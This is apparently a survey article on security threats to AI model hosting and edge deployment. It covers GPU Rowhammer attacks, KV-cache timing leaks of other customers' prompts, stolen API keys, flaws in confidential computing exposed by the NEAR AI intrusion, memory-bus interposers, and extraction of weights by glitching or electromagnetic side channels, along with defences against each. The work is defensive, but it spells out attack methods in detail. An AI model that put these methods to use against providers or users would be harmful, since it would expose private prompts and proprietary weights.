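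Until 2026, turning on ECC was enough to stop these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame it by producing far more bit flips. Earlier attacks used most of their reads on decoy rows, which served only to divert the chip's protection. The researchers found that this protection acted only about once in every 72 refresh commands, so most of the time they could concentrate on the rows that cause flips and read them almost seven times as often. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute, down from as much as 22 hours.

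With ECC on, they attacked the A6000 in three ways:

- **Crashing the card.** Two flips in the same 16 bytes are an error that ECC detects but can't repair, and the card shuts down until someone resets it. This happened about once an hour.
- **Three flips.** ECC mistakes these for a single flip, "repairs" the wrong bit and carries on. The researchers found one such case and used it to get root access, even with the IOMMU on.
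- **Two flips and a quick program.** The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on a failing card. The attackers needed less than one to change the host's memory. This worked only with the IOMMU off.

Preparing for root access took about four days, and the researchers had the machine to themselves. This would be harder if the provider moved customers between cards. Customers who rent a whole virtual machine usually have root access there already, so gaining it matters less to them than to customers who should be confined to a container.

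Nvidia issued new guidance in August 2026. A summary from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU rather than relying on ECC or a driver update alone. Some customers can't follow this advice. Lin, Qu and colleagues tested the A4000, A4500 and A5000 on rented cloud machines, and the provider gave no option to turn ECC on.

GPUThor caused no bit flips on the cards the researchers tested with HBM, the memory in large data-centre GPUs such as the A100, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. MIG prevents one customer from tampering with another's data in this way by keeping their data in separate banks of memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also prevents it, by giving whole GPUs to one virtual machine. None of these papers reports an attack outside the researchers' own tests. Such attacks could follow the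 release of GPUThor's code, which the team planned to publish on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

### What a fast answer reveals about another customer

Someone who can only send prompts to a model, and can't run programs on the accelerator, may still learn what other customers have written. If an inference server finds the opening of a prompt in its KV cache, it skips processing that part, even if the cached text came from another customer.

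Suppose a clinic's app starts every prompt with a patient's diagnosis, followed by 1,000 tokens of standard instructions. An attacker has the same app and knows the instructions. The server takes 40 milliseconds to handle any request, plus 0.1 milliseconds for every token it hasn't cached. The attacker sends the instructions with different diagnoses in front:

| Diagnosis in the attacker's prompt | Tokens to process | Time to the first token |
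|---|---|---|
| Asthma | About 1,000 | 140 ms |
| Diabetes | About 1,000 | 140 ms |
| Epilepsy | Almost none | 40 ms |

The third answer comes early because somebody recently sent the same text about epilepsy. The attacker doesn't learn who sent it unless the prompt also contains a name the attacker can guess.

The order of the text matters a great deal. If the instructions came before the diagnosis, they would be in the cache whatever the diagnosis was, and a correct guess would save only the few tokens of the diagnosis, perhaps half a millisecond. Ordinary delays could easily hide that. The attacker also can't repeat a guess to get a better measurement until the server discards the text that the first attempt put in the cache.

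In experiments, researchers have nevertheless recovered whole prompts. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) discusses three attacks, PROMPTPEEK, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, and gives a success rate of 100% for reconstructing victims' prompts. A busy public service would be a harder target, because load from other users makes cache timings unreliable (*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, 2026). The attacker needs an account with the same service, requests that reach the same cache, and a good idea of what the victim might have written. Such an attack would be hard to notice, since its requests look like ordinary prompts.

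Addagada traces all three attacks to the same cause. The server looks up cached text by a key it calculates from the tokens alone, so identical text from two customers has the same key. The proposed fix, KVGov, adds a secret value tied to the customer's login to this calculation. The attacker's guess then produces a different key and doesn't match the victim's cached text, even when the guess is correct.

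Separate caches use more memory and processing time. For the model with 80 layers described earlier, which needs about 330 kilobytes per token, a standard introduction of 2,000 tokens takes up about 0.66 gigabytes. If 50 customers each need their own copy, the copies take up 33 gigabytes, or about 40% of an 80-gigabyte GPU. The server also has to process the introduction 50 times instead of once. Customers who send only short or unusual prompts would lose much less, because they had little to share.

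A provider doesn't have to separate everything. It could share its own public instructions between customers and keep apart whatever they add. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, propose a defence based on selective sharing, and Addagada argues that a variant of KVGov can also preserve reuse between customers. The difficulty is deciding which text is public. A company's standard instructions may contain trade secrets, for instance, even though thousands of its users send them every day. (Timing and packet sizes can also reveal text to someone watching the network, who needs no account at all.)

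### Stolen credentials and computing time

Stealing a customer's key is much easier than breaking through any of these boundaries. Cloud providers offer hosted models through an interface and charge for each token. Anyone with a suitable key can send prompts, and the provider charges the key's owner. An attacker can use the models or sell access through a proxy.

This happens regularly outside laboratories. Sysdig described one such operation in 2024, named the practice "LLMjacking", and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The attackers who copied keys from LiteLLM servers could use them in the same way. The owner has to check the provider's usage records to detect the theft, because the prompts go straight from the attacker to the provider without passing through the owner's machines. A spending limit also helps, because it works even when nobody is checking those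 records.

A key to a rented machine is more dangerous because it may give access to the customer's weights and data as well as the accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes 16 days of unauthorised activity at Brev, an Nvidia cloud service. The intruder may have obtained keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines, though the investigation found no evidence of misuse. If a provider stores its customers' keys together, one break-in can expose many customers at once, even if the provider separates their machines well.

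### From a hosted model into the provider's network

A customer who uploads a pickle model to a hosting company may be able to run programs inside the company's network. These programs may be able to do harm without escaping their container if they can connect to an internal database, a queue of other customers' requests or the cloud's metadata service.

In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face's hosted inference service, ran commands on the server and obtained credentials from the metadata service. Wiz also reports that container escapes gave it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which also run models for customers. The researchers found these weaknesses in live services and reported them.

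The attacker needs only an account that allows uploads. A provider can make the attack much less useful by blocking connections from customers' containers to internal addresses, including the metadata service, and by giving each container credentials for that customer's data only. Both are ordinary measures, and they help even if an uploaded model runs code in a way that no scanner recognised.

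## Confidential computing and what it protects

The provider's administrators control the machine, so restricting what a customer's container can reach doesn't protect against them. Disk encryption protects stored weights, and network encryption protects a prompt until it reaches the server, but the server has to decrypt both to run the model. During inference, the prompt, the answer, the weights and the KV cache are all readable in memory, and anyone who controls the hypervisor or the host's operating system can copy them.

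Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. In a data centre, this area is usually a whole virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead.

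Most of a language model's computation runs on the accelerator, so a TEE that covered only the CPU would leave most of the data exposed. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, available on the H100 and newer data-centre GPUs, extends the protection to the GPU. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta are deploying services that use combined CPU and GPU protection. Meta, for example, uses it to summarise WhatsApp messages that the company itself shouldn't be able to read.

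### From start-up to the first prompt

Suppose a hospital wants to send patients' questions to a rented machine of this kind. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the hardware's part in the exchange, and Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the client's. Together they look roughly like this:

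1. **Measured start-up.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, known as the measurement. The GPU starts in its confidential mode.
2. **Signed report.** The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
3. **The client's check.** The hospital's app verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the one published for the provider's source code. It does this before it sends any patient data.
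4. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the app encrypts the question so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it. A company with secret weights can use the same check, sending the key that unlocks them only to a machine that passes. The GPU also withholds the keys for its link to the processor until the reports have passed.
5. **Encrypted link.** The processor encrypts what it sends to the GPU, and the GPUs encrypt their traffic with each other. The host carries this data but can't read it.

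The client also has to be sure that nobody has swapped a key in transit. Miller describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells private inference. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it. An insider at Venice could have substituted another key and read the answers, even if the TEE was sound. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had missed the flaw.

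### Who the TEE keeps out

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the party that secures it, such as Intel, and from whoever controls the data. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and the program inside. The promise covers less than the word "confidential" suggests:

| Threat | What the TEE offers |
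|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine reads or changes memory | Protection |
| The operator, or an intruder in the hypervisor, does the same | Protection |
| The operator watches which parts of memory the program uses | Little; Intel leaves this to the program's developers |
| Someone attaches a device to the memory modules | Little; Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the program inside | None |
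| The operator switches the machine off | None |

Protection from the hypervisor is valuable in itself. The attacker at NHN Cloud put malicious code on hypervisors, where it may have been able to read the memory of ordinary virtual machines. A working TEE would have kept that memory encrypted, although the code could still have stopped the machines.

### The cost in speed

Providers will avoid a protection that takes away much of their capacity, and measurements of this loss vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a small loss on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger one on a machine rented from Google. Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer B200.

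| Source | Test | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Inference on H100s | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | Two models, each on one H100 | 15% and 17% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | A large model on four or eight B200s, with tuned software | 1.5–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | A small model on one B200, with SGLang as released | 34–39% less throughput |
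| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | About 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the lower speed. Users would also have waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

Asad and Grunseid traced the largest performance losses to software. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, but every command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each decode step, adding about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 and cutting throughput by a third. The remedy is to bundle the commands so the GPU can replay them together.

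SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate thread reduced the performance loss on a single GPU to below 1% in a test with another model. Encrypting the traffic between several GPUs still takes time, mostly during prefill, so the percentage loss is larger for short answers. For one large model, it was 14% with answers of 256 tokens and about 1% with answers of 2,048.

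Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they also published the bad results, and their explanation accounts for the gap. An operator who installs standard software and switches on confidential mode should expect something closer to the higher figures. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, which makes it harder for large installations to run prefill and decode on separate machines.

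### The NEAR AI intrusion of 8 November 2026

NEAR AI sells access to language models that run inside TEEs, and it publishes the code and settings so anyone can check them. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed the requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

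Miller explains that the attack used an SGLang management function that updates a model's weights and turns the data it receives back into running code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with an administrator password, but NEAR AI never set one. The company's own proxy was the only barrier between the function and the internet, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through. Unsafe deserialization combined with a missing login is a familiar weakness, and in this case it occurred inside a TEE.

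The attacker then moved to other systems. NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker stole account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside its TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' keys. A TEE keeps outsiders from seeing what is inside, but it doesn't limit where a program inside can connect, so operators still need ordinary network restrictions.

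A careful client could have used attestation to verify that the server had genuine Intel and Nvidia hardware and had started with the published software and settings. These checks could pass while the attacker was reading prompts, because the processor takes its measurement at start-up, and code added later to a running program would not normally change it. The TEE's encryption did not stop the attacker either, because SGLang has to decrypt a request to answer it, and the attacker's code ran alongside SGLang.

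Some users probably took "confidential" to mean that nobody else could read their prompts. That would also have required SGLang and the proxy to be free of serious flaws, which a hardware signature cannot prove. NEAR AI wrote in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment.

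Publishing the settings did help outsiders find part of the problem. Miller reports that teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, noticed in August that the management functions required no password. In September it noted that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component called dstack. Attestation is most useful when someone competent has examined the program it identifies, and here that work was left mostly to volunteers.

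It is still unclear whether anyone's confidential prompts were read. NEAR AI says prompts could have been observed only on 8 November, while Miller puts the break-in between 6 and 8 November. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) notes that the company had not said whether it contacted people whose requests passed through the server. Brave, the browser maker, uses NEAR AI's TEEs for some chats with its Leo assistant, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of them.

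A service can also advertise a TEE without using it properly. Phala, another provider of private inference, suffered a breach that Miller thinks a TEE should have stopped, but the server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers.

### An operator who watches memory accesses

In both of those cases, the attacker got around the hardware's protection. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dishonest cloud operator could learn a prompt while Intel's TDX worked as designed. Their tool, TDXRay, runs on the host and never decrypts the virtual machine's memory.

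The leak occurs when the server splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a large table, where each piece has a fixed place in memory. The host can temporarily block access to a page of memory, wait for the program to request it, and then check the CPU's cache to see which 64-byte part of the page the program used. The host's operator can send its own prompts beforehand to learn which location holds which piece of text, and then reconstruct other people's prompts from the sequence of locations. Lee and colleagues report that the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals. Confidential mode on the GPU doesn't help, because tokenization happens on the CPU.

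In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied that developers can prevent such attacks in the software inside the TEE by following its guidance. This is possible but difficult. The usual defence, oblivious RAM, makes memory accesses look the same whatever the program is reading. Lee and colleagues found that a standard version tripled the wait for the first token on average. Their design, OTRO, keeps several shuffled copies of the table and reshuffles the used ones in the background. It added almost no delay for prompts of realistic length, though the operator could still see how long a prompt was.

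This weakness matters because the attacker is the cloud operator, whom a TEE is supposed to exclude. Until inference software includes a defence like OTRO, customers on Intel machines should assume that a determined operator could recover their prompts. The tests covered only Intel's TDX, on three generations of server processors.

### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker who can open the server can also insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Two attacks from autumn 2025 use this method, and they threaten the CPU's side of the TEE. A data-centre GPU's memory is inside the same package as the chip, so it has no slot for an interposer.

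Both attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the result depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical. An attacker can't decrypt it but can recognise it, or replace newer ciphertext with an old copy. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by changing an input to the encryption at every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up that protection in its server chips so that they could encrypt 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

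TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. When a program signs something, it works through its secret key a few bits at a time, using an entry from a small table for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of every entry, then watched which ones appeared during signing. A single signature was enough to reveal the key an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestation reports. They also needed control of the operating system to direct the right data to the memory module they were monitoring.

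Battering RAM interferes with the memory instead. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory. A switch then makes the interposer redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The results come from an abstract by De Meulemeester (2026), and the price comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the attack was developed.

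| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result on Intel | Read and changed SGX memory; took a key used for attestation | Took the attestation key of a fully updated machine; forged SGX and TDX reports |
| Result on AMD | Forged attestation reports; planted lasting backdoors in virtual machines | Took signing keys from a confidential virtual machine |

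Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the attack no longer requires a well-funded laboratory. Chuang and colleagues also showed that a forged Intel report could undermine GPU attestation. They presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran a language model chat page that passed the checks without a TEE.

### Does the vendors' reply hold in a rented data centre?

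Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. In response to Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, if the attacker has physical access. It therefore planned no CVE, so scanners that look for CVEs won't flag the problem. Some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that helps protect against redirected addresses. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel still treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD likewise promises no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't fix the encryption in existing chips.

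The reply is reasonable for most threats in a well-guarded data centre. Neither another customer nor a criminal who breaks in over the network can reach the memory slots. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about large cloud providers. A TEE still gives real protection to a hospital that mainly fears other customers, stolen administrator passwords or a hypervisor flaw.

The reply is much weaker when the customer wants to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator owns the building and decides who may open a server. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for the attack, and warns that it leaves no trace. Even specialists can misjudge what the vendors promise. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe physical access to the server as part of the standard threat model for TEEs, although both manufacturers exclude such attacks.

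Guards at one data centre also can't stop an attacker from forging attestation reports elsewhere. The attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign reports for an unprotected machine. A client that checks only whether Intel's certificates are valid would accept those reports and send its prompts to that machine. The danger is greater with small or anonymous providers than with a large cloud company whose machines the customer reaches directly.

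Clients can guard against this by checking which machine signed the report as well as which software it runs. Intel suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors in known, secure locations, and report that several TEE services are building such checks. These checks again require clients to place some trust in the operator, because someone has to confirm that the location is secure.

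Physical security isn't always enough to protect attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind these keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Customers who rely on attestation therefore have reason to reject reports from that generation of chips.

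## Edge side: machines an attacker can physically reach

Edge machines rarely have the guards and locked doors that Intel and AMD rely on. A drone may even come down on someone else's land. An attacker who takes such a machine home can work on it for weeks, and can often buy another to practise on.

Companies run models on edge devices because the cloud is too slow or too hard to reach. A drone has to avoid a tree at once, even when it has lost its connection. A sensor that predicts when a factory machine will fail would use a lot of bandwidth if it sent every reading to the cloud. Processing recordings locally also helps privacy, because fewer of them leave the building. But the model's owner has to leave the weights on a machine that a stranger can pick up.

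### Four kinds of attacker

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have:

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Choose what the sensor sees and watch the result | Find inputs that fool the model, or train an imitation on its answers |
| Software control | Run an app, driver or operating system outside the TEE | Copy weights from ordinary memory |
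| Device capture | Read the storage, use debug ports, measure signals, cause simple faults | Extract firmware, keys or weights |
| Laboratory access | Open the chip's package and put probes on the circuits | Read signals that never leave the chip |

An attacker lower in the table can't necessarily do everything listed in the rows above. For example, someone who steals a camera doesn't automatically control the software in its TEE. Some faults can also be caused without physical access. Two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, used software to misuse the processor's power controls and cause faults in Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX, respectively.

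Oesch and colleagues argue that a claim of security should also state the attacker resources it assumes, including time, equipment, number of measurements and number of captured devices. Without these figures, a device described as resisting physical attack could be one that withstands an afternoon of tampering with simple tools or one that withstands a year of laboratory work.

### Debug ports, firmware and a faulty voltage

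A debug port lets engineers stop a processor and read its memory. If the manufacturer leaves it active, an attacker may need nothing else. Other connectors can be just as useful. The Starbleed attack broke the encryption on two older families of Xilinx FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can configure) through the port that loads the circuit design. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a 2025 talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, describes a USB attack on the start-up software of an Nvidia chip used in two older versions of Tesla's Autopilot computer.

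An attacker can also copy the firmware, the software stored in the machine, directly from its memory chips. Early Autopilot computers stored their data unencrypted. Newer ones encrypt it and run only software with a valid signature, a defence known as authenticated start-up or secure boot. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, describe how it works on Tesla's Hardware 4 board:

1. Code built into the security processor reads Tesla's root certificate, which vouches for all its other signatures, from a separate memory chip.
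2. The processor calculates the certificate's hash and compares it with a hash stored permanently inside the processor.
3. If they match, the processor uses the certificate to check the next program. That program checks the one after it, and so on.

The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and briefly lowered the processor's voltage during step 2. Occasionally the comparison passed when it should have failed, and the computer then accepted any software they had signed. They controlled the voltage with a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, after removing the parts that keep the supply steady. On the one chip they measured, the attack worked in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at 33 attempts a second.

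Tesla's weights arrive encrypted, and the computer decrypts them only inside protected memory in the NPU. But the decryption key passes through the memory of another processor, and the researchers list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. The chip's root keys seem to be safe, because software can use them through the hardware but can't read them. Handling the weight key the same way would probably have protected it too.

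Owners and investigators may have good reasons to break in. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of a talk on an earlier version of this attack, points out that Tesla's protection also stops outsiders from getting camera recordings that could help explain a crash.

### Recovering weights from electromagnetic signals

An attacker who can't get the key can measure the chip while it works. Changing a stored bit takes a little power and produces a faint electromagnetic signal. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used these signals to recover weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras.

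They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a small probe between components next to it. An oscilloscope took 10 billion samples a second. Each recording, or trace, covered one run of the model on an input they knew. The GPU calculates a layer as a running sum:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

If the attacker knows the old sum and the input, the only unknown is the weight. Suppose the old sum is 5 (0101 in binary) and the input is 1. A weight of 2 makes the new sum 7 (0111), which changes one bit, while a weight of 3 makes it 8 (1000), which changes three. The attacker predicts the number of changed bits for every possible weight, about 35,000 in the 16-bit case, and compares the predictions with the traces. Over many inputs, the predictions for the correct weight match the traces best. The attacker then knows the new sum and can move on to the next weight.

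| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |

The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model with millions of parameters, so this was a small part of it. Recovering one 16-bit weight took about six minutes once the traces were ready. At that rate, a million weights would take over eleven years on one machine, though an attacker could divide the work among many. Horvath and colleagues thought a well-funded company or state could extract the whole model. They assumed the attacker already knew the model's layers, but the signal can also reveal those. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that different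 types of layer leave recognisable patterns in a power trace.

Recent simulations give good reason to doubt that more computers would be enough. *BarraCUDA* used random weights and predicted that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first ones. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated the attack on trained models and gave the attacker noise-free measurements. To get a copy as accurate as the original, the attacker needed 5,000 traces for a model with eight layers and 20,000 for one with eleven. For a model with 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million.

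One cause is that data varies less in the deeper layers, so there are fewer differences to measure. Another is rounding, which can make several guesses for a weight lead to exactly the same predicted signal. In 16-bit floating point, for example, the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding 0.003 to 8 leaves 8. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA*, know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. For a large model, stealing a key, as on the Tesla board, looks far more practical.

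Smaller models can be easier to steal. *BlackJack* (2023) reports that 100 power traces were enough to recover every weight of a tiny network on a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in simple sensors. An attacker may also need only part of a large model, because if the developer only added an adapter to a public model, only the adapter's weights are secret.

The measurements are improving too. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano, using a few hundred thousand traces and inputs they chose. They also detected signals related to a language model's weights from a metre away, through glass. For that experiment they used a desktop graphics card and assumed they already knew the neighbouring weights, and they don't consider it practical yet.

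### Running part of a model in a TEE

Authenticated start-up keeps out modified software and, if the device also refuses old versions, software with known flaws. It can't protect weights from other programs once the device is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to do that, but TEEs on small devices usually have little memory and can't use the accelerator, so most designs run only part of the model inside one.

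| Design | What the TEE does | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Runs selected layers | The other layers |
| TEESlice | Runs the private parts, which the designer separates before training | The public parts |
| Slalom | Checks the accelerator's results and can hide the inputs | All the weights the accelerator uses |

DarkneTZ makes it harder to discover whether a person's data was used in training, but it doesn't keep the whole model secret. TEESlice deals with a weakness in earlier designs of this kind. If a company built its private model from a public one, an attacker can download the public model and use it to work out much of what the TEE hides. Slalom can detect when an accelerator returns false results, but not when it copies the weights.

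Other designs disguise the weights before the TEE sends them to the GPU. The GPU does the multiplication, and the TEE removes the disguise from the result. The disguise has to be simple to keep this fast, such as reordering the columns of a table of weights, scaling them or adding a limited kind of noise.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show why this fails. Reordering and scaling the columns doesn't change the proportions between the numbers within each column, and the noise leaves those proportions intact enough to recover. An attacker who knows the public base model can therefore match each column to its original, then correct the scaling with a little further training. The attack produced accurate copies of models protected by several published schemes, using less than 1% as much data as the original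 training.

Two other papers report similar results. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovers all the weights, layer by layer, when a scheme reuses a fixed set of noise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, which was designed to hide the directions. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise but have tested it only against their existing attack. Until such a scheme withstands attackers who adapt to it, owners should treat any weights that leave the TEE as exposed.

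### Masking and shuffling

Even if a model's weights are perfectly disguised in memory, the chip still emits signals that an attacker can measure. Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts that add up to the original, so measuring one part reveals nothing about the number. A weight of 0.3 might become 5.1 and −4.8 in one run, then −2.2 and 2.5 in the next. Oesch and colleagues cite a 4.7- to 5.4-fold increase in area-delay product, which is the size of the circuit multiplied by the time it takes. A chip twice the size that took two and a half times as long would have a fivefold increase, which few battery-powered devices can accommodate.

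Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead and hides from the attacker which weight the chip is using at a given moment. However, researchers have recovered the order from the same kind of measurements, so the part of the chip that sets the order needs protection too.

A third method changes the weights themselves without changing the model's answers. Take a layer with weights *W* and biases *b* (numbers added to each sum), followed by an output layer with weights *V* and biases *c*:

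*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)  and  *z* = *Vh* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The device picks a matrix *P* that reorders the neurons and a matrix *D* that multiplies each by a positive number. It then stores

*W*′ = *DPW*,  *b*′ = *DPb*,  *V*′ = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹

Suppose *P* swaps two neurons, and *D* multiplies the new first neuron by 2 and the new second one by ½. For the input *x* = (2, 1):

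| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | ReLU(1×2 + 2×1 + 0) = 4 | ReLU(6×2 − 2×1 + 2) = 12 |
| Second neuron | ReLU(3×2 − 1×1 + 1) = 6 | ReLU(½×2 + 1×1 + 0) = 2 |
| Output | 2×4 + 1×6 + 1 = **15** | ½×12 + 4×2 + 1 = **15** |

This works for every input. Scaling by a positive number passes straight through ReLU, so *h*′ = *DPh*. The output layer then undoes both changes:

*V*′*h*′ = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹*DPh* = *Vh*

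The method hinders attacks like *BarraCUDA*, which compare millions of measurements of the same weights, but the device has to choose a new *P* and *D* often. If it does so only when it restarts, the attacker can leave it running. Positive scaling also preserves each weight's sign, which gives the attacker partial information.

Transforming the weights doesn't protect against inputs that fool the model or against someone training an imitation, because the model still gives the same answers. An attacker who reads the transformed weights from memory has a working copy without reversing the change. Rounding can also make the outputs differ slightly, and some common alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and sigmoid, don't allow the scaling.

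### Locked models and watermarks

A hardware-locked model gives correct answers only on a device that holds a secret key, so a copy of the file alone is useless elsewhere. But Oesch and colleagues describe an attack that recovered information about such a key without reading it from the device, by studying the locked weights and comparing them with the model's answers. Someone who keeps the captured device can also continue using the model.

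Watermarks help only after a model has been stolen. The owner can hide a pattern in the weights or train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret input. Finding the same pattern or answer in a competitor's product is evidence of copying. To trace the theft to a particular device, the owner must put a different mark in each device's copy, and the marks have to survive further training and attackers who compare several copies. Watermarks don't help if the thief uses the model privately.

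### One captured machine and the rest of the fleet

A manufacturer usually installs the same model in every machine of a given type, so a painted pattern that fools one captured drone should fool all the others.

Manufacturers could give each device a slightly different model, so that an attack developed on one device is less likely to work on another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a tool for this, mainly for phone apps, in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026). It adds neurons, changes weights and rearranges layers while trying to keep the model accurate. This reduced the success of these attacks by 49% on average and by 81% at best, so many still worked. Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as the attacker captures more devices, and they want researchers to measure this. The manufacturer would also have to test and update many models instead of one.

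Using different models helps little if the devices share a password or a firmware flaw. Each device should therefore have its own credentials that grant as little access as possible, and none should hold a key that can sign updates for the others. The owner can then cancel a stolen device's credentials without affecting the other devices.

Owners can check devices remotely through attestation or by sending test inputs with known answers. Test inputs are especially useful against a malicious model that arrived as an official update, because it would have a valid signature. But they can miss a change that affects only rare inputs, and a compromised device may detect the test inputs and answer them correctly. Disconnecting every suspicious device is unsafe if some are drones in flight or heart monitors.

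### How the Verkada attackers reached the cameras

In 2021, intruders reached Verkada's cameras remotely. The company's support staff used a server to adjust customers' cameras in bulk. According to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident, this server was misconfigured and exposed to the internet, and it held administrator credentials. The attackers used these credentials to sign in to a support website from which staff could open customers' cameras. The credentials also bypassed two-factor authentication, which Verkada (2021) acknowledged the day after it discovered the breach. The hackers told Fortune (2021) that they had found a login for a "super" administrator account online.

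The attackers could have opened 150,000 cameras, but Verkada estimates that they opened at most 4,530 and that the breach affected 97 customers. The attackers also sent simple commands to 25 cameras, which showed that someone with a support account could run programs on the devices.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Verkada of weak password rules, encryption and network controls. Verkada settled and agreed to set up a security programme with outside audits. Its $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails.

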